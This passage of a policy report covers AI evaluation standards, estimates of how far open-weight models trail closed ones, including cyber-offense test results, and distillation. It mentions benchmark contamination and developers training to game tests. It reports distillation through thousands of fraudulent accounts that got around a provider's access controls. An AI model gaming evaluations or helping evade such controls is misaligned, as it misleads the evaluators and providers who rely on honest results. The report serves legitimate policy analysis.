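NIST has since turned to narrower questions of method. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. NIST invited comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible tests "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on how reliably AI agents perform. In a related publication, NIST AI 800-3, the agency uses results from 22 models to show how evaluators can state the uncertainty in a score.

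Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) refers readers to NIST's draft benchmark guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for problems that arise in testing agents. A draft can therefore influence practice abroad before NIST has finished it.

NIST AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026), on monitoring AI systems after deployment, mostly describes what is missing. It draws on three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 and a review of the research literature. The report sorts the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions, and records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents. NIST then held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists future work, including updating the agency's guide to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

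### Formal standards from ISO/IEC and the European bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint committee. Their members are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute and the British Standards Institution. Experts, many of them company employees, write the text. Each participating country has one vote, and a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

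Developing a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months, so a standard that named a particular test could be several model generations out of date when it was published. ISO and IEC have had more success with standards for how organisations work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages its AI systems, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks, and does not depend on the ability of any one model.

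In Europe the main bodies are the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their members are also national bodies. They adopt a European standard if 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them to produce standards to support the AI Act by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to shorten their procedures, partly by allowing some standards to skip the final vote.

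NIST can publish a draft within months, but a new president can end the policy it was meant to support. A standard approved by dozens of countries is harder for one government to abandon, but also harder to correct.

### How a voluntary text gains force

In the United States, voluntary AI standards come to bind most directly through government purchasing. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where agencies test and use AI tools such as chat and code generation. CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on tests, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI will also help write guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and develop tools for measuring them afterwards.

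Bordoloi (2026) reports in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of 2026. A company whose model does badly in CAISI's tests could lose those customers. How much pressure this creates depends on whether agencies turn down models with poor results. GSA presents the partnership mainly as a way to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

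Purchasing has gone further with NIST's older security guidance. Acquisition rules and the government's cloud programme require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* suggests that a NIST draft on AI data centres, open for comment until 25 September 2026, could enter contracts in the same way. That would help protect closed models from theft. Purchasing has less effect on a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the government, although an agency could still demand test results from the American company that hosts the model.

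Private contracts can have a similar effect. In March 2026 two banking associations asked CAISI for something like a "nutrition label", a standard set of facts about an AI system with more detail where the risk is higher. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the associations wanted the guidance to remain voluntary. But if banks refused to buy from suppliers without the label, those suppliers would have little choice but to provide it.

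Legislatures can also write a standard into law. Under the EU's AI Act, once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's official journal, the law presumes that a developer who follows the standard meets the duties it covers. Developers may show compliance in other ways, but the standard is usually the safer choice. Until a European standard exists for general-purpose models, developers of those models can rely on a July 2025 code of practice. In the United States, California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety plans. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they found the violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

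Insurers could charge more, or refuse cover, if a company did not test its models in a recognised way, though there is little evidence that they do. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) claims that test results increasingly inform underwriting, but this is one little-known group's statement in a comment letter.

Courts can use a voluntary standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use another NIST draft, on AI and cybersecurity, this way. American courts do not have to treat a standard as decisive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not yet carry them. A developer that followed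 NIST's guidance could likewise lose if the court thought it had omitted an obvious precaution. For open-weight models, a plaintiff would also have to prove that the release contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the attacker ran a private copy and left no logs.

### Which questions are ready for a standard

Test conditions are ready to be standardized. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same open-weight model if they use different prompts, tools or hosts. The 2025 draft of NIST AI 800-1 already recommends that developers describe each test in enough detail for others to repeat it. A standard could also require testers to state who hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on.

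Methods for comparing models are nearly as far along. NIST distinguishes between comparing one model with another and measuring how dangerous a model is in the real world. If two models attempt the same hacking exercises, the results can indicate which would be more useful to an attacker, but not how much harm either would cause. Such comparisons are enough to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

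A standard record of each release would also be practical. It could list the access the developer gives, the safeguards it has added, the evidence that they work and the tests it has run. People who disagree about the danger of open weights could still agree on this list.

There is not yet a common threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. NIST warns that a model may look dangerous in an inexpensive test and much less so under realistic conditions. Testers often cannot imitate attackers safely, and many attacks depend on equipment or materials that a model does not supply. Singapore AISI's guide does not cover how to interpret results or run adversarial tests of safeguards. CAISSI did not begin seeking comments on NIST's draft about measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until November 2026. A threshold based on uplift would first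 need agreed ways to measure it.

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations shows the problem with fixing a number in a rule early. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Distillation can lower a student model's training compute further. The Commission can change the number and can designate models below it, but contracts or foreign laws that copied the figure might not change with it. If the rule used a benchmark score instead, developers could train their models to stay just under the limit while the underlying ability continued to grow.

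The 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1 asked each company to set its own threshold, a way to make progress without a common one. If companies also published their thresholds before testing, outsiders could check whether they kept to them.

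## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones. Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late April 2026, was about two months behind on tests DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on tests CAISI chose.

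Evaluators usually estimate the gap by scoring an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that did at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. Scoring is the hard part, because models are often scored on different tests, and a gain of five percentage points means more on some tests than on others.

### From test results to an ability score

CAISI bases its scores on item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. Students' marks on different exams are not directly comparable, because one exam may be harder. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

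It uses the simplest form of the theory, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance *p* that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 12% of the time when its ability is two units lower.

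The evaluators know which models solved which tasks, but not the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties. A typical fitting program starts with guesses for these values, calculates how probable the recorded results would be if the guesses were right, and adjusts the guesses until that probability is as high as possible. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Only the differences between these values matter, so the evaluators can set zero anywhere on the scale.

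For the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI fitted results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would not outweigh one with thirty.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like chess Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61% of the time.

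The models' total scores differ by less than this. On a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. One reason is that benchmarks mix tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose V4 Pro's chances on three tasks are 99%, 50% and 1%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5's chances are 99.9%, 93% and about 12%. The average rises from 50% to 69%, or about twice the odds, because the first task is too easy and the last too hard to show much difference.

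The method reduces a model's abilities to one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking can get the same score as one that is fair at both. It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well.

Another difficulty is that CAISI's 35 models are a small group by the standards of human exams. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting tools in 18,000 simulated conditions, using data from six common benchmarks. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle them sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. The simulations did not examine CAISI's own fit, so they do not show that its ranking is wrong, but they are a good reason for CAISI to publish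 the fuller account of its method that it has promised.

### From a score gap to months

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) counts a model as part of a country's frontier if its estimated ability is higher than that of every earlier model from that country. To compare progress over time, it fits a straight line by least squares through each country's frontier models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model that could reason at length before answering. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines is the lag in months.

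The lag in months is the score gap divided by the monthly gain of the leading models. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the leading US models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between its release and that of GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error of 28 points for V4 Pro equals only about half a month of lag.

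The period used to measure the pace of progress can affect the estimated lag more than the margin of error does. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 999 and came out two and a half months earlier, in February 2026. At that faster pace, a 460-point gap would equal a lag of about four and a half months instead of eight and a half. Matching V4 Pro with an older model that has a similar score avoids this problem, and fitting a line through many releases reduces it.

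### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and published the results in May 2026. Two were held out, meaning their questions were private. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a "semi-private" set that a few outside parties may have seen. The cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult exercises in breaking into practice systems.

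| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
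| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two science benchmarks. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on the hacking exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and these three results are the main reason its overall score was low.

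On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, however, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to have held the model back.

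V4 Pro was inexpensive for its ability. CAISI compared the model's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar performance and prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three benchmarks drive the eight-month result: the hacking test, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest with item response theory. It also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's weighting strengthens the objection. If we count only the nine benchmarks in the table, the hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 each make up a whole subject area, and PortBench is half of another. The three therefore account for half the weight, while the three mathematics benchmarks together account for a fifth.

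However, the mathematics benchmarks could hardly have shown a gap, because all four models scored at least 90% on them. The three benchmarks that Brand and Lambert criticise are also the ones that best separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.6. The eight-month figure therefore describes how V4 Pro compares on difficult, less familiar work. People who need a model for science questions or competition mathematics would notice a much smaller gap.

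### UK AISI's study of cyber abilities

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. For the July paper, the institute tested V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, in two ways.

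The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

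The second test used simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months before GLM-5.2.

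V4 Pro did worse on the simulated networks than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, although UK AISI's headline range stops at seven. The institute treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it could not sustain a long plan.

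UK AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, which leaves out any advantage the cheaper ones get from extra attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 71 runs of V4 Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 97% of the time. The true figure could be far lower, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will tend to fail at the same step every time.

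UK AISI acknowledges several limits to its tests. It did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders to respond to an attack and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results also cover only cybersecurity. Since the 2025 tests were internal, outsiders cannot check how comparable they are with the new ones.

The study could not establish that the gap would keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that matched every closed model up to February could still need a long time to match those two. The next prominent open-weight release, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% in the joint US and UK cyber assessment, against an average of 76.2% for top US models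 (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

### Epoch AI's general estimate

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of three months, or about seven points.

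The four-month average lag is hard to reconcile with the eight-point gap. Epoch AI compares that gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The scores of individual models also suggest a longer lag. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, the top open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level between August and November, five to eight months before its release. Brand and Lambert, using a chart based on the same index, estimate that the gap has ranged from three to seven months since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. That range is a safer summary than the four-month average.

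The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that interval would put the model more than eight months behind, and a score at the top would put it level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller than this, because the intervals for the other models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that part of the error affects all the models and cancels out when they are compared.

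### Measurements since August 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general measurement, from 3 December 2026. It uses an index that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among open-weight models, at 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The leading closed model in December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

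On the same index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days. The gap has not steadily narrowed or widened, since the Llama model was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in 2026.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's autumn estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. That estimate is at the upper end of UK AISI's July range.

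Other evidence conflicts on whether the gap is closing. UK AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch AI's average gap rose from three months to four. Brand and Lambert read CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap. CAISI's July report matched GLM-5.2's overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older. That six-month lag is not quite comparable with CAISI's earlier figure of eight months, because CAISI had left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, and added a new hacking test.

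In June 2026, Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* that open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero around 3 December 2026 if its recent decline continued. He warned against relying on one index and repeated the analysis for 18 separate measures. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka's figure for the lag was 93 days, although he used a different Artificial Analysis index.

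In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history of language models, because a test that was hard in 2023 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026. Once closed models score near 100% on a test, open-weight models can catch up on it while still trailing on harder work. Item response theory can link old and new tests through the models that took both, but only if there are enough of those models.

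### Contamination and held-out tests

The table gives the estimates for the two models that several evaluators tested. Some of its figures come from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that matches open-weight models with earlier closed ones on Artificial Analysis's main index.

| Source | Tests | Lag of V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own results | Selected by the developer | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
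| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis's main index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Not given | 4 months |
| CAISI | All subjects | 8 months | 6 months |

The developers' own tests give the shortest lags. One possible reason is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers. This can happen by accident, since popular benchmarks are widely available online. A developer can also train a model on similar problems until it does better on the test than on the work the test represents.

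Evaluators use held-out tests to prevent this. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions in its main index "to prevent gaming". It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a public science test on which models scored too high for the results to be useful.

CAISI's results are consistent with contamination but do not prove it. V4 Pro came within five percentage points of Opus 4.6 on the public software test but trailed it by 16 on the private PortBench. GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness on PortBench. But the private tests also demand different skills, and V4 Pro did badly on the hacking exercises even though they are public. Closed models' training data can be contaminated too, and contamination changes the measured lag only if it raises one group's scores more than the other's.

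A better check would use new questions that match a public benchmark in subject and difficulty. If V4 Pro's score fell much further than Opus 4.6's on the new questions, contamination or narrow training would be the likely cause. If both fell equally, the lag would stay the same.

Keeping a test private gets harder each time someone uses it on a closed model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers, where it controlled the questions. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, so the questions passed through other organizations' computers. Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage if any leak.

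### Test conditions and effort

A model's score also depends on how many tokens it may use, because a tight limit can hurt a model that reaches the right answer slowly. CAISI allowed one million tokens per task in PortBench and the hacking benchmark, and half a million in SWE-Bench Verified. It counted output tokens in full and discounted input tokens. UK AISI checked for this effect on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

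The software around a model also affects its measured performance. Evaluators usually give every model the same simple program for running commands and reading the results. Brand and Lambert argue that this understates what models can do, because developers train them to work inside more elaborate coding tools. They want evaluators to use the tool and prompts best suited to each model. Brand thinks a better comparison would show open-weight models closer to the frontier than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks it would show closed models further ahead.

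The prompt alone can change a model's score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, the scores were 5–10% lower. On benchmarks where the leading models are only a few points apart, a difference of that size could change which older model is judged equal to the open-weight one, and shift the estimated lag by months.

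A standard set-up is easier to repeat and treats all models alike, but a tailored one comes closer to what a determined user could achieve, which matters more for judging misuse. An evaluator could report results from both, and the difference would indicate how much the lag depends on the effort put into tailoring.

### Which models and dates count

Estimates of the lag can only include closed models that the evaluator knows about. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 three months before release, the capability existed about five months before anyone could download an equally capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also had its model before publishing it, so private development makes the true lag longer than the measured one only if closed developers hold their models back for longer than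 open-weight developers do.

The date of an open-weight release can be ambiguous too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said it would publish the weights on 4 November. The lag is 52 days if measured to the announcement and 64 if measured to the planned release of the weights. The announcement date is better for judging how quickly Moonshot caught up, but the release date matters more for misuse because Moonshot could monitor or block users until then.

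After an open-weight model is released, the lag grows by one day each day until a better one appears. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and had grown to 93 by 3 December. Measuring the lag only on release days will therefore give a shorter estimate than averaging it over the whole year, even if both use the same scores.

Some widely quoted figures, such as CAISI's eight months, compare countries. CAISI's figure is the gap between the best US and Chinese models, whether or not their weights are public. It is also a reasonable estimate of the gap between open and closed models, but only because the best open-weight models now come from China and the best closed ones from the United States. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier, but a comparison between the two countries would have missed that gap because Llama is a US model.

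The two gaps could diverge again. If a US company released an open-weight model as good as its closed rivals, the lag between open and closed models would vanish, but China's position would stay the same. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, open-weight models could fall behind while Chinese ones kept up. In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

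Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that, when comparing the US and China, people in Washington mix capability test results with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which matter little to frontier AI. A government that wants to predict how soon a capability will be free to download needs to know the lag between open and closed models, regardless of the developers' nationality.

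### Lag and danger

The lag is a relative measure, so it cannot show whether a capability is dangerous. A model that trails by six months might be harmless if the leading closed model is harmless, but if the leading model can already help someone cause serious damage, an open-weight model could do the same six months later, or sooner if the task needs less than the leading model's full ability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on known software flaws, although it was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

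A shorter lag does not always mean greater danger. The lag can shrink because open-weight models improve faster, whether through distillation or independent work. It can also shrink because closed developers delay a release, which gives nobody a new ability from an open-weight model.

The lag still helps estimate how long defenders have to prepare after a closed model first shows a worrying ability. An average over many subjects can overstate or understate that time. GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's overall measure but only four on its cyber measure, so a security agency that planned around the overall figure would have expected two more months to prepare than it had.

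## Distillation and how much it transfers

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a developer time and money, and US security agencies say that six Chinese companies depend on it. Outsiders do not know how much of the Chinese models' ability came from American models. The published evidence consists mostly of counts of the answers the companies collected, with little on how much their models improved.

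### The original method

Large models are expensive to run, so developers try to transfer what these models have learned to smaller ones. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small student model to match the probabilities that a large teacher model gives to every possible answer. The probabilities of the wrong answers give the student information that the correct label alone does not. For example, an image model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake the car for a carrot.

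The teacher calculates a score *z* for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Trained networks usually give one answer almost all the probability, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes, so the student learns little about the others. The method therefore divides every score by a "temperature" *T* before converting it:

*q<sub>i</sub>* = *e*<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*</sup>

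Suppose a teacher model scores a photo of a dog as 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "cat". At a temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the wrong answers count for more in the student model's training.

The student minimises a loss with two parts:

*L* = (1 − *w*) *T*<sup>2</sup> *H*(*p<sub>T</sub>*, *q<sub>T</sub>*) + *w* *H*(*y*, *q*<sub>1</sub>)

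The first part compares the student's softened probabilities, *q<sub>T</sub>*, with the teacher's, *p<sub>T</sub>*. The second compares the student's ordinary probabilities, *q*<sub>1</sub>, with the correct label, *y*. *H* is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small weight *w* on the correct labels. They multiplied the first part by *T*<sup>2</sup> because softening reduces its influence on training by about the same factor.

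If the student scores the dog photo 3 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", training on the label alone lowers the wolf score most, because "wolf" is the student's most likely wrong answer. Training on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2 lowers the cat score most, because the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.19 and the teacher gives it only 0.09. The student therefore learns that a dog looks more like a wolf than like a cat.

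In a test on handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 errors. A smaller student network made 146 errors when it trained normally and 74 when it also learned from the teacher, which closed 91% of the gap. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

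### Learning from text alone

A company that sells access to a language model usually provides only text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, points out that the original method is impossible without the teacher's probabilities. Developers instead collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them one token at a time. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the loss, which for one answer is:

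*L* = −Σ<sub>*t*</sub> log *P*(*r<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the question, *r<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th token of the answer, and *P* is the probability the student assigns to that token given everything before it.

The text contains less information about each choice. In the dog example, the teacher would usually answer "dog", and the student would need many answers to the same question to learn that "wolf" came second. But a long answer that includes the teacher's reasoning contains thousands of choices and shows how the teacher solved the problem. That makes the reasoning valuable to competitors. According to Interconnects, this is probably why Google stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning.

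A developer that has the teacher's weights can calculate the teacher's output probabilities and use other losses. One is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for an output and *q* is the student's. It penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs the teacher might produce. According to *Reasoning Scaffolding* (2025), this can make the student overestimate the teacher's rare outputs. The reverse version, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), penalises the student for producing outputs to which the teacher gives low probability. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer and the teacher scores it, so training corrects the student's own mistakes.

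An open-weight model can be a more useful teacher than a slightly stronger closed one. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today* that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers use a teacher model's outputs mainly in the middle of training, after the student model has learned to predict ordinary text. The teacher's worked answers show the student how to reason through a problem or use a tool. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

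Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. A teacher model's answers provide a good start, but a developer can manage without them. DeepSeek trained an early reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient than starting with examples of reasoning, and the model behaved a little oddly. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models, so he has an interest in defending the practice.

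A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing tasks or grading answers that a computer cannot check automatically. Beren thinks varied tasks and reliable grading are harder to obtain than starting examples, so a teacher that supplied the tasks and grading could matter more than his argument allows. Lambert doubts that teachers do this on a large scale, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive.

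### The allegations

After R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) makes a more detailed allegation, that three Chinese companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives Anthropic's counts, along with token estimates based on Interconnects' assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

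| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on censored topics | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |

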